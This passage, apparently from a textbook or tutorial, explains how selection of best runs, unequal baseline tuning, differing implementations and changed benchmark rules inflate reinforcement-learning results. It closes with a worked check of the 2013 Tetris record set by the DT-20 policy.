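An average of several runs is still inflated if the researcher chose them for their high scores. If someone does 50 runs of the invented algorithm and averages the top five, the result will be about 489. The five scores will also have a standard deviation of around 29 points instead of 70, because they all come from the top of the distribution. A 95% interval calculated as if there had been only five runs would be about 489 ± 36, which excludes the true mean of 370. If the 50 runs also used different settings, part of the lead would be a real benefit of tuning, and the researcher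 could measure how much by doing new runs with the winning settings.

Selection can happen within a single run too. Researchers often test the policy at intervals during training and report the highest result. Suppose a policy has stopped improving, and its true average score is 370 at ten successive checkpoints. If each test consists of ten games, the highest of the ten results will be about 419, and the extra 49 points are luck. Keeping the best checkpoint is a reasonable training rule, since some policies get worse late in training, but the reported score should then come from new games.

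According to Agarwal and colleagues, some papers reported the maximum score during training, including the 2015 *Nature* paper on deep Q-learning. Others took the maximum across runs, including the 2018 paper on IMPALA, a system for training across many machines. Agarwal and colleagues consider it relatively safe to average the scores from the final training episodes instead.

They also measured how much such rules can matter on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games on which an algorithm gets only 100,000 steps per game, or two to three hours of play. Papers on two methods, CURL and SUNRISE, had reported gains over DER, an earlier algorithm for learning from little data.

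CURL's published score for a run was the maximum of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those published for CURL. They also trained both algorithms 100 times per game and tested each policy over 100 episodes after training. This comparison strongly favoured DER, so the published ranking was probably the wrong way round. The CURL team had done 20 runs, when three or five were usual on this benchmark, but extra runs only make a score more precise and don't remove the bias from taking the maximum.

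The SUNRISE team tried eight settings on each game, with three runs of each, and reported the best setting for that game. To imitate this, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a setting that had no effect and took the best of eight groups of runs. They found that this selection could explain much, though not necessarily all, of SUNRISE's improvement over DER.

The formula for the expected maximum suggests why the effect was so large. In the invented example, the mean of three runs has a standard error of 70/√3, or about 40 points. The best of eight such means (c_N = 1.42) will be about 58 points above the true mean, a 16% gain even though the setting has no effect. Choosing the setting separately for each game adds a similar bias to every game's score. If the researcher instead chose one setting for all 26 games, most of the random variation would average out. With similar spreads on every game,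 the bias would shrink by a factor of √26, to about 11 points.

### The case for the best run

Researchers in evolutionary computation, which searches for good solutions through random variation and selection, had a similar dispute. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) quotes Eiben and Jelasity's 2002 argument that practitioners often care about the best solution found in a certain number of runs or days, and that the average is "not that relevant" to them. For example, an engineer might train 20 robot controllers in simulation, test them all and install only the best one.

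Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, tried to refute the main argument for reporting the best result. Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016), in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation*, summarise their objection as being that another researcher cannot reproduce a best result, so it can't serve as a measure of the algorithm. Birattari and Dorigo recommended the mean, but agreed that running an algorithm N times and using the best result is "perfectly legitimate" and that research methods should take the practice into account.

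Agarwal and colleagues reply that someone who trains algorithm A 20 times and keeps the best run is using a different algorithm, which they write as A^N, with N = 20 here. The whole batch of 20 runs counts as one run of A^N, so its best score is a sample of one. A fair report of A^N would need several batches.

This answer allows for a user who wants the best of 20 runs. For the engineer, the erratic algorithm in the first example is a better choice than the steady one, even though their means are equal. Ivković and colleagues make the same point about optimisation, where variation towards better solutions is an advantage. But the engineer has to carry out all 20 runs, identify the best policy reliably and use it on a task like the one in training. The steady algorithm is the better choice for a robot that learns while it works, because nobody can discard its bad runs in advance. Tanaka and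 Mahmood give this kind of learning as a reason to care about variation, since a failed run may be dangerous.

Ivković and colleagues propose reporting quantiles, which are the scores that given shares of runs reach. If a share p of runs reaches a certain score, the chance that at least one of n runs reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Four runs have a 94% chance of at least one score at or above the median. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one score in the top tenth.

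They object to reporting best results, except when a solution is better than any in the literature. Researchers should report such a solution because it provides information about the problem, even if it reveals little about the algorithm. One example is the Tetris policy published in 2013 that cleared 51 million lines.

### Plotting the expected best against the number of runs

A single best-run figure answers the engineer's question for only one value of N. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) suggest plotting the expected best score for every number of trials from one up to the number run, which requires no new experiments. They developed the method for language processing, where each trial used randomly chosen settings, but it also works for repeated training runs.

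Sort the B observed scores from lowest, v₁, to highest, v_B. The estimate for a budget of n runs is the sum over all j of

v_j × [(j/B)^n − ((j − 1)/B)^n]

The part in square brackets is the chance that v_j is the highest of n random draws from the observed scores, with repeats allowed. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average whenever n is more than one and the scores vary. They give an unbiased version, which averages the maximum over every possible set of n different runs. It is the sum over all j of

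v_j × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score v_j is the highest in a set when the other n − 1 members all come from the j − 1 scores below it.

The five invented scores (280, 320, 380, 420 and 450) form ten pairs. The highest score is 450 in four of them, 420 in three, 380 in two and 320 in one, so the expected best of two runs is 414.

| Runs available, n | Dodge and colleagues' estimate | Tang and colleagues' estimate |
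|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 370 |
| 2 | 405 | 414 |
| 3 | 422 | 434 |
| 4 | 431 | 444 |
| 5 | 436 | 450 |

These curves are useful because the better method can depend on the budget. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a neural network at judging the sentiment of sentences, using 50 trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the network was ahead after that. A table of the best scores from 50 trials would have shown only that the network won. In another experiment, they compared three ways of representing words, and each was the best choice for some amount of computing time.

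The right-hand end of a curve is unreliable. When n equals B, the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score, which is the figure the curve was supposed to improve on. Tang and colleagues simulated experiments with 50 scores and calculated bootstrap intervals for the expected maximum. By n = 20, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. It makes sense to stop the curve well short of B, because 20 runs can give a reasonable estimate for the best of three or five, but not for the best of 20.

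Both formulas assume the trials are independent, so they don't suit tuning by hand, where each trial depends on the last. Dodge and colleagues also plot the same scores they use to choose the winner, so their curves still include luck in the test. In reinforcement learning, the researcher can remove this luck by testing every policy twice, ranking the policies by the first test and using the second test's scores as the values v_j.

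### What to show beside the mean

Readers who see how widely the runs varied can judge what good, typical and bad runs look like. Tanaka and Mahmood studied ways of showing this variation by training PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. They defined a run's performance as its average return over the whole of training, whereas most of the examples above use final test scores.

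They argue against using standard errors and confidence intervals for this purpose, since both shrink as runs are added. The standard deviation doesn't, but it describes a distribution well only if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. A statistical test rejected a bell shape for about two-thirds of their algorithm-task combinations. On the pendulum task, the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not reach the cluster of failed runs.

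Their alternative is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the full range of scores on the task:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum score − minimum score)

They compared PPO, SAC and two newer algorithms, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, on 21 tasks where all four learned something. The average spread was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. The largest spread in their experiments with ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, was 5%.

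An algorithm that always fails will have almost no spread, so a small spread isn't good in itself. For this reason, the analysis left out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. The spread should always appear with a mean or median.

Percentiles can also show that a result does not depend on selective reporting. Tanaka and Mahmood trained DQN (deep Q-learning) and a later algorithm, Rainbow, 100 times each on five Atari games. Both varied a lot, with average spreads of 17% and 14% respectively. But Rainbow's 5th-percentile runs averaged 49% on the normalised scale, compared with 28% for DQN's 95th-percentile runs. Even a comparison of Rainbow's poor runs with DQN's good ones would therefore favour Rainbow.

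One recommendation for learning curves is to draw every run as a faint line and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The usual plot of a mean with a shaded band can mislead when some runs succeed and others fail, because the mean curve may not resemble any individual run.

Estimating extreme percentiles takes many runs. Five runs have only a 23% chance of including one from the worst 5%, and it takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that accuracy depends on the number of runs, but still prefer percentiles to the standard deviation for samples as small as five. With 20 runs or fewer, the simplest solution is to show every score. Writing "370 (280, 320, 380, 420, 450)" takes little more space than "370 ± 70" and requires no assumption about the distribution. The interquartile mean, which is popular for benchmarks with many tasks, can't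 replace this information because it leaves out the lowest quarter of scores.

### Selection by automated search

Automated search can make N much larger than a researcher's own trial and error would. If the roughly 230 candidates in an *RLDiscover* search had all been versions of the invented algorithm with the same true mean of 370, and each had received three full runs, the highest three-run mean would have been about 113 points above that true mean.

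Li and colleagues used staged screening to save computing time, but it also limits this bias. Under the same assumptions, choosing the best of five finalists by their three-run means adds only about 47 points.

Correcting a score like this requires training the winning algorithm again, not just testing it on new games, because the search selects an algorithm instead of a trained policy. Li and colleagues did this for the winners on their five PPO tasks and four DQN tasks. Seven of the nine scored lower than at selection, by between 0.001 and 0.071 on a normalised scale where 1 is the top of the task's reference range. The other two scored higher. Chance alone would produce seven or more drops out of nine about 9% of the time, so the count is weak evidence of bias, although drops are what one would expect from selection. The team published the new scores instead of the selection scores.

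This is better practice than most, but the check could have been stricter. Their protocol uses the same three training seeds for every full evaluation, so the new runs probably repeated the seeds that helped choose the winner. Their detailed record also lists re-evaluations for only eight of the 17 SAC tasks. The missing nine include the robot-arm tasks with the largest gains, such as the 141-fold one. They do report a separate audit in which they confirmed that they could reproduce every winner's score.

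### Rules for reporting a best run

1. State N, and count everything that the winner competed against. Eight settings with three runs each and ten checkpoints per run give 240 scores, even if the paper describes the experiment as "three runs".

2. State the selection rule, including which test decided the winner and how many games it had. Fix the rule before looking at the results.

3. Report the mean and the full spread of all the runs, including the failures, at least as prominently as the best score.

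4. Retest the winner and publish the new score, even if it is lower. For a policy or checkpoint, this means new test games. For an algorithm or a group of settings, it means new training runs with new seeds.

5. Compare best scores only when both methods had the same N and the same tests. If the numbers of runs differ, compare the expected best at a budget that both sets of runs can support.

For the example with 20 runs and five-game tests, a report that follows these rules could be this short: "We trained 20 policies and excluded none. They averaged 370 points over 1,000 games each (standard deviation 70, range 238 to 503). We chose one policy by its score in a separate five-game test. It averaged 525 in that test and 480 over the 1,000 games."

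## Comparing a new method with earlier results

A researcher with a fair average for a new method still needs an older method's score to compare it with. They can copy the score from the older paper, rerun the original code, or reimplement the method from its description. Any of these can make the new method look better for reasons unrelated to the new idea.

### Copying, rerunning or reimplementing

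Copying a score from an earlier paper saves rerunning the method, and for some expensive systems it is the only option. But the score depends on conditions that the researcher often can't check, such as the length of training and the amount of tuning. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience instead of practising. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that researchers in this field typically quote baseline scores straight from earlier papers and so pass on the faults of earlier comparisons. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) say in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* that some copied scores even come from a different version of the task.

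A mean copied from an earlier paper may also lack a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose an older paper reports a mean score of 370 from five runs, with no spread, and a new method averages 440 over 20 runs with a standard deviation of 70. If the researcher treats 370 as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the lead is 70 ± 33 points, which suggests a real improvement. But if the older runs also had a standard deviation of 70, Welch's method gives 70 ± 85, a range that includes zero.

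Rerunning an earlier method's original code allows researchers to test both methods under the same conditions. The main risk is that the original settings, chosen for other tasks, may work poorly on a new one. Old code can also be hard to run. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, had trouble installing the original DQN code. They instead used the version in Dopamine, a Google library, because DQN's authors had vouched for it.

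Reimplementing a baseline lets it share most of its code with the new method, so that only the intended part differs. But a bug or missing detail usually makes a baseline worse, and a researcher who hopes to beat it has little reason to look for such errors. Henderson and colleagues advise checking that a baseline at least matches its originally reported performance. This check requires a task and the rules from the original paper, even if the main comparison will use different ones.

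Rerunning the earlier method is usually the best choice when its code works and enough compute is available. The score copied from the earlier paper is still useful in a separate column, because if the rerun scores far below it, the gap needs an explanation before anyone claims to have beaten the method.

### How much the code matters

Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO from two public code libraries, rllab and OpenAI Baselines, with what they describe as the same settings. On the HalfCheetah task, the average return was 3,576 with rllab and 1,046 with Baselines. On Hopper, Baselines gave the higher return, 2,965 compared with 2,021 for rllab. A researcher comparing a new method with TRPO could therefore make TRPO look stronger or weaker on either task by choosing the library.

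Some of the HalfCheetah gap may come from unequal training. Both versions ran for 500 iterations, and for another comparison in the same supplement the team gave rllab 20,000 steps per iteration, four times their default. But large differences remain in their main results, where every version trained for two million steps (five runs each, ± standard error):

| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
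| Original | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

On HalfCheetah, five runs are too few to tell whether rllab or Baselines performs better, but the original code leads Baselines by about six standard errors. On Hopper, Baselines leads rllab by about 13 standard errors.

The network's design can matter even more. With PPO on HalfCheetah, a policy network with two layers of 64 units scored 2,201, while a larger one, with layers of 400 and 300 units, scored −1,180. Keeping the small network but changing its activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, raised the score to 2,971.

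Giving every method the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because a setting that suits one method can make another perform badly. On HalfCheetah, switching from the smaller policy network to the larger one raised DDPG's score from 4,198 to 5,579 but lowered PPO's from about 2,200 to about −1,200. DDPG's lead therefore grew from about 2,000 points to about 6,800.

These differences can also lead researchers to credit the wrong part of a method. PPO's designers presented it as a refinement of TRPO, and many people attributed its better scores to clipping, a new way of limiting how far each update changes the policy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that its paper barely mentioned or left out. They include rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and starting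 from different initial weights. To separate the two explanations, they tested each algorithm with and without these code details, training at least 80 agents for each average:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with PPO's code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

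On Hopper, PPO led TRPO by 470 points, and adding the code details to TRPO raised its score by 423. On Walker2d, adding them to TRPO closed only about half of the gap, but removing them from PPO eliminated its lead. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat PPO by 224 points. The Humanoid comparison slightly favors TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set. Still, most of PPO's advantage on these tasks came from changes that anyone could have added to TRPO.

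Implementations of the same algorithm in widely used libraries still produce different results. Hundal and colleagues tested five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. Even the three better ones differed significantly from one another in nine games. The team also repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, which reversed two of the three outcomes they tested. They identified 23 papers, published from 2017 to 2024, that treated implementations as interchangeable.

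An algorithm's name isn't enough to identify a baseline, so authors also need to give the library, its version and every setting they changed. If the new method includes incidental improvements, the baseline should get them too.

### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Suppose a "new" method is an exact copy of the baseline under another name. Its true average score depends on its settings, with a mean of 370 points and a standard deviation of 40 across settings. Single runs with the same settings vary by 70 points, as in the earlier examples. The researcher tries 50 settings of the new method, with three runs each, and keeps the best. For the baseline, the researcher picks one setting without testing.

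The 50 recorded means have a standard deviation of √(40² + 70²/3), or about 57 points. The highest is expected to be c₅₀ = 2.25 standard deviations above the overall mean, so it will be about 498. Roughly half of its lead over the overall mean is luck, and its true average is about 433.

| Comparison | New method | Baseline | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 settings against one, reporting the tuning scores | 498 | 370 | 35% |
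| 50 settings against one, reporting new runs | 433 | 370 | 17% |
| 50 settings each, reporting new runs | 433 | 433 | 0% |

New runs remove the part of the lead that is due to luck, but removing the rest requires tuning both methods equally. After unequal tuning, adding more runs makes the false conclusion look better supported. With 100 new runs of each method, the 63-point lead would be more than six standard errors from zero, which would seem like overwhelming evidence that one method is better even though both are the same algorithm.

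Tuning the baseline need not take much computation, because the first few settings bring most of the benefit. In this example, trying ten settings would raise the baseline's true average to about 413, and trying 25 would raise it to about 425. Omi and colleagues found a similar pattern in offline learning. On continuous-control tasks, such as moving a robot's joints, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials. But the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so enough trials to find good settings may still be too few for a close comparison.

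They also found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Seeds therefore account for much of the uncertainty once the tuning is good, but running more seeds can't compensate for poor tuning.

### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

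Researchers sometimes report the runs they used to choose the settings, as in the first row of the table above. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how tuned settings perform on new seeds. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm must swing itself upwards, using several automatic tuning tools with a budget of ten full training runs. Lower scores are better.

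DEHB's tuning score was a very poor guide to how its settings performed on new seeds. The settings scored 71 on the single seed used for tuning and 341 on new seeds, where lower scores are better. Simple random search did better on the new seeds, scoring 78 in tuning and 137 on new seeds. Using three tuning seeds narrowed the gap for random search to 88 against 99, but DEHB got worse as the number of tuning seeds rose from one to five. Lucky selection alone doesn't explain DEHB's result, since averaging over more seeds should reduce luck.

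Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method the same tuning budget and testing all of them on seeds not used for tuning. They point out that comparing the new method's results on its tuning seeds with the baselines' results on new seeds is unfair. In the invented example, using the tuning seeds would add about 65 points to the new method's score.

Tuning with too few seeds can also make a comparison's outcome less stable. In simulated experiments in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers tuned on two of six tasks and then evaluated on all six. Their conclusions varied more when they used three seeds to choose settings than when they used 100.

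The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a baseline as strong only if it is tuned at least as carefully as the proposed method and given at least as much computing time. Its two-sentence sample wording for a paper gives the number of tuning runs and then the number of separate test seeds. The experiments in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use 200 trials in each tuning run, on seeds that can't coincide with those used for evaluation.

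A method that modifies an existing algorithm can be compared with the original using less tuning. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) kept each baseline's existing settings in both the original and modified versions, tuned only the two settings that the modification added and, in one set of experiments, repeated the winning choice on 20 additional seeds. This isolates the effect of the modification well, but the modified version still gets an extra search. A similar search over two of the baseline's own settings would show how much of the gain comes from searching. The comparison can also be biased against the modified version, since the existing settings suit the original algorithm and may not suit the modified one.

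### A simple method against published results

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) compared its method with scores copied from earlier work. Its policies multiply the robot's observations by a table of weights, with no neural network. The training algorithm, ARS, makes small random changes to the weights, tests each change in both directions, and moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward.

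After a million steps, ARS reached 3,047 on Hopper, compared with about 2,300 for PPO, and 2,345 on HalfCheetah, compared with about 1,900. It did much worse than PPO on Walker2d, reaching 894 compared with about 3,500. The PPO figures are approximate because Mania and colleagues read them from graphs in an earlier paper.

The comparison had several of the weaknesses described above. To match common practice, the team tuned ARS separately for each task and reported results on the same three seeds they had used for tuning. They then ran ARS on 100 new seeds. It succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. At that rate, ARS would succeed on three independent seeds less than 1% of the time, yet the three-seed table lists it as reaching the target score on Walker2d.

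The evidence for a precise ranking of ARS against PPO is weak, but the evidence that these tasks don't require a neural network is much stronger. On Humanoid, ARS found linear policies with an average reward above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. Earlier papers had presented high scores on such tasks as evidence for complicated methods without first testing a simple one.

### When the benchmark's rules change

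A fair comparison also needs the same task, and a familiar name doesn't guarantee that. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, reviewed how researchers were using the software behind the Atari benchmark. They found differences in the rules that authors often ignored when comparing scores:

- Some researchers ended a training episode when the agent lost one life, and others when the game was over.
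- Some measured training in episodes and others in frames. Good agents survive longer, so a fixed number of episodes gives them more practice.
- Some tuned on a few games and tested on the rest, while others tuned on every game separately.
- Some reported the average after training, and others the best checkpoint, which is biased upwards for the reasons given in the previous section.

The original software was also deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could get a high score by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which searches for a good sequence and replays it. They then introduced the rule, mentioned earlier, that randomly repeats the agent's previous action. They compared the Brute with DQN and Sarsa(λ), an older learning method that used hand-designed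 features.

| Algorithm | Asterix, old rule | Asterix, new rule | Space Invaders, old rule | Space Invaders, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute | 6,909 | 308 | 1,432 | 148 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 4,173 | 3,411 | 723 | 583 |
| DQN | 3,501 | 3,123 | 673 | 687 |

On Space Invaders, the new rule exactly reversed the ranking. Machado and colleagues concluded that only the Brute's scores fell substantially, but Sarsa(λ)'s scores also fell by 18% on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders. These drops are larger than the improvements many papers claim.

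Scores from before and after the change can't be compared in one table, because no single conversion factor works for all three algorithms. Suppose a new method scores 3,300 on Asterix under the new rule. It would look worse than DQN, which scored 3,501 under the old rule, although DQN scores only 3,123 under the new one. The error can just as easily favour the new method. Tetris has a similar problem, since researchers have used several sets of rules for it.

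A researcher who can't rerun an Atari baseline can at least copy a score obtained under the same rules. Machado and colleagues published results for DQN and Sarsa(λ) on 60 games under the new rule, at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

### Which gains survive retuning

Researchers had early warnings that new methods were beating badly tuned old ones. SimPLe, which learns to predict what the game will do next, appeared to beat Rainbow on Atari 100k. As *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recounts, van Hasselt and colleagues showed in 2019 that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger. In 2021, another team improved DQN significantly just by replacing its optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights.

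Retuning older methods can raise their scores enough to change the result of a comparison. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) reports new evaluations of two older offline methods, ReBRAC and FQL, mainly with a larger discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight. On a set of maze tasks, ReBRAC rose from a published 81 to 95.9 and FQL from 79 to 88.1. A new method that scored 90 would have beaten both published figures but lost to the retuned ReBRAC. On a harder set of mazes, FQL had led ReBRAC by 4 to 2, but after retuning ReBRAC led by 12.9 to 6.5.

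Two larger studies gave many offline methods comparable tuning budgets. In one, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies with each of ten algorithms on nine datasets, drawing the settings at random from a fixed range. They then simulated a user choosing among eight of those policies with a limited number of test episodes. This shows how many test episodes a method needs to find a good policy, and one that needs hundreds may be useless on a real robot. However, their confidence intervals come from resampling the same 20 policies, so they may understate the uncertainty from training.

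Omi and colleagues tried about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset, and analysed 109 datasets. Their summary scores average the best quarter of each algorithm's settings. Runs with new seeds gave nearly the same overall ranking.

| Method | Nine datasets, equal testing budgets | 109 datasets, about 200 settings each |
|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | Best at some budget on five datasets | Competitive on some data, weak on human demonstrations |
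| IQL | Best at some budget on four datasets | Led on data from trained agents, weak on human demonstrations |
| MOPO, MOReL and COMBO | Outside locomotion, never above sixth of ten and never ahead of behaviour cloning | Not included |
| CQL | Not among the two strongest overall | Last of ten on continuous control, third of five on Atari |
| Behaviour cloning | Ahead of MOPO, MOReL and COMBO outside locomotion | Near the middle on continuous control, and first on Atari with filtered data |

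Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the dataset, and the filtered version copies only the better episodes. It needs the least computation of any method in the table and often finishes near the bottom of published comparisons, so its results after tuning are the most awkward for the field. MOPO, MOReL and COMBO learn a model of the environment and use it to generate extra training data. Their designers originally tested them only on simulated locomotion, and the methods' advantage didn't extend to other tasks.

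The gains of IQL and ReBRAC held up best, but neither method was always best. Tuning also reversed the order of some methods. On 49 datasets, for example, IQL did worse than BCQ when both used published or closely matching settings, but better after tuning. These studies cover only offline learning, so they don't show how many claims about ordinary reinforcement learning would hold up under the same tests.

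### Testing the difference itself

Even when both methods are scored fairly, the gap between them may be no larger than chance would produce. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap, as many readers do, can give the wrong answer.

Suppose two methods have 20 runs each, a standard deviation of 70, and means of 370 and 420. Their 95% intervals are 337 to 403 and 387 to 453, which overlap. But the difference has a standard error of 70 × √(2/20), or 22 points, and its 95% interval is

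50 ± 2.02 × 22, or about 5 to 95

The confidence interval for the difference between the two means excludes zero, so the difference is significant. Checking whether the means' separate intervals overlap is too strict because it adds the two margins of error, as if both means were likely to be wrong by the full margin in opposite directions. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller than their sum.

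Intervals that don't overlap are normally safe evidence of a difference, provided they are wide enough. On HalfCheetah, Henderson and colleagues gave bootstrap intervals of 999 to 1,464 for TRPO and 1,920 to 4,165 for PPO, yet the t-test gave p = 0.067. The bootstrap intervals were too narrow because each method had only five runs.

The interval for the difference should be in points as well as percentages because, unlike a difference in points, a percentage difference depends on which algorithm is the denominator. In the same experiments, DDPG's lead over ACKTR on HalfCheetah was 62%, with an interval from −32% to +123%, which includes zero. Calculated from the same ten runs, ACKTR's shortfall against DDPG was 38%, with an interval from 15% to 75%, which excludes zero.

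For the paired design described earlier, the interval for the difference is

mean difference ± t × (standard deviation of the differences)/√n

where n is the number of pairs. Suppose both methods train on the same ten randomly generated mazes, and the new one leads by 50 points on average. If the maze strongly affects the score, with a correlation of 0.8 between matched runs, the differences have a standard deviation of about 44 points and the 95% interval is 18 to 82. Ignoring the pairs would give −16 to 116.

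### When to claim a new state of the art

A claim to the state of the art is a claim about every earlier method on the benchmark, including ones that the researcher would rather not test. It is justified when all of these conditions hold:

1. The comparison includes the strongest earlier methods, after a search of recent work, and a simple method as well.
2. Every method uses the same task version, amount of training and evaluation protocol.
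3. Each baseline matches or exceeds its published score under the original rules.
4. Every method gets a comparable tuning budget, and the final scores come from new seeds.
5. The interval for the difference excludes zero for each of the strongest rivals.

The fifth condition doesn't need a Bonferroni correction for the number of rivals. The claim fails if any one comparison fails, so testing more rivals makes a false claim less likely. The correction is for claims that succeed if any one of several tests is significant.

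Weaker evidence can support a narrower statement:

| Evidence | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| All five conditions hold | "New state of the art on this benchmark, under this protocol" |
| Fair tests against some rivals, but not all the strongest | "Outperforms A and B with equal tuning budgets" |
| Reliable lead over a baseline that kept its published settings | "Scores higher than A with A's published settings" |
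| Copied score, same rules | "Higher than the score reported for A" |
| Copied score, different rules | No ranking, and a separate table |
| The interval for the difference includes zero | "The lead was 50 points (95% interval −16 to 116)" |
| One policy, tested over many new episodes | "The highest-scoring policy reported under these rules" |

To say that a new method "matches the state of the art" is to claim that the two methods are nearly equal, and a non-significant difference isn't enough to show this. The claim needs an interval for the difference that lies entirely within a margin fixed in advance, such as 20 points either way. An interval from −16 to 116 is too wide to show that the methods are nearly equal, and because it includes zero, it doesn't establish an improvement either. The researcher then needs more runs or has to leave the ranking open.

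## Checking the 2013 Tetris record step by step

Researchers have tested learning algorithms on Tetris since the 1990s. In 2013, Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer announced a new record in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*. Their policy, DT-20, cleared an average of 51 million lines per game, compared with 36 million for the best earlier policy. They also compared the algorithm that produced DT-20 with an older one. This comparison needs a separate check from the record because it is a claim about two algorithms rather than a single policy.

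### Tetris as a benchmark

Pieces made of four squares fall one at a time onto a board 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. They come in seven shapes, and the player decides how to turn each one and where to drop it. A full row disappears and counts as one line. The game ends when the next piece no longer fits. This eventually happens in every game because no player can survive certain sequences of pieces.

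Most researchers use a simplified version of Tetris. The policy receives only the current piece and selects a column and an orientation, and the piece drops straight down. The board still has about 10⁶⁰ possible configurations.

A typical Tetris policy tries every placement of the current piece, gives each one a value, and picks the highest:

value = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w₉ × feature₉

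The features are simple measurements, such as the height at which the piece lands or the number of rows that contain a hole. DT-20 consists of nine weights, and its weight for rows with holes is −9.48, so it strongly avoids burying empty squares. The choice of features greatly affects the score. On a smaller, ten-row board, the same algorithm averaged 3,000 lines with these nine features and 500 with an older set of 22.

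### Two ways to find the weights

The older algorithm is the cross-entropy method (CE), which finds weights by trial and error. On the standard board, Gabillon and colleagues ran it like this:

1. Draw 100 random sets of weights, using a separate bell curve for each weight.
2. Play one game with each set.
3. Keep the ten sets with the highest scores.
4. Centre the bell curves on the average of those ten. Set the widths from their spread, plus a fixed amount that stops the search from narrowing too early.
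5. Go back to the first step.

CE has to play whole games, which take longer as the policies improve. Each piece adds four squares and each completed line removes ten, so a game of 20 million lines takes about 50 million pieces.

The newer algorithm, classification-based modified policy iteration (CBMPI), plays short sequences instead. It starts from a large collection of boards. For each board, it tries every placement, plays a few more moves with the current policy, and counts the lines cleared. It then adds an estimate of how many more lines the policy would clear from there. Finally, it searches for nine weights with which the policy would have chosen the best placements on those boards. This search uses a method closely related to CE, but it works from stored results and needs no further play.

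The number of simulated moves in each iteration is therefore fixed in advance:

moves per iteration = (m + 1) × boards × placements per board

where m is the number of extra moves. With 8 million moves, m = 2 and up to 32 placements, CBMPI can use about 83,000 boards.

### The published scores

Gabillon and colleagues compared their two best policies with DU and BDU, two policies that CE had produced in 2009. Each score is an average over 10,000 games.

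| Policy | Algorithm | Small board (10 rows) | Standard board (20 rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DU | CE | 3,800 | 31 million |
| BDU | CE | 4,200 | 36 million |
| DT-10 | CBMPI, trained on the small board | 5,000 | 29 million |
| DT-20 | CBMPI, trained on the standard board | 4,300 | 51 million |

The averages over 100 training runs are much closer together. On the standard board, CBMPI averaged 21 million lines after six iterations and CE averaged 20 million after eight. The journal version, *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration and its Application to the Game of Tetris* (Scherrer, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), gives 20 million for both. DT-20 therefore scores about two and a half times as much as a typical policy from the algorithm that produced it.

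### How much one game can mislead

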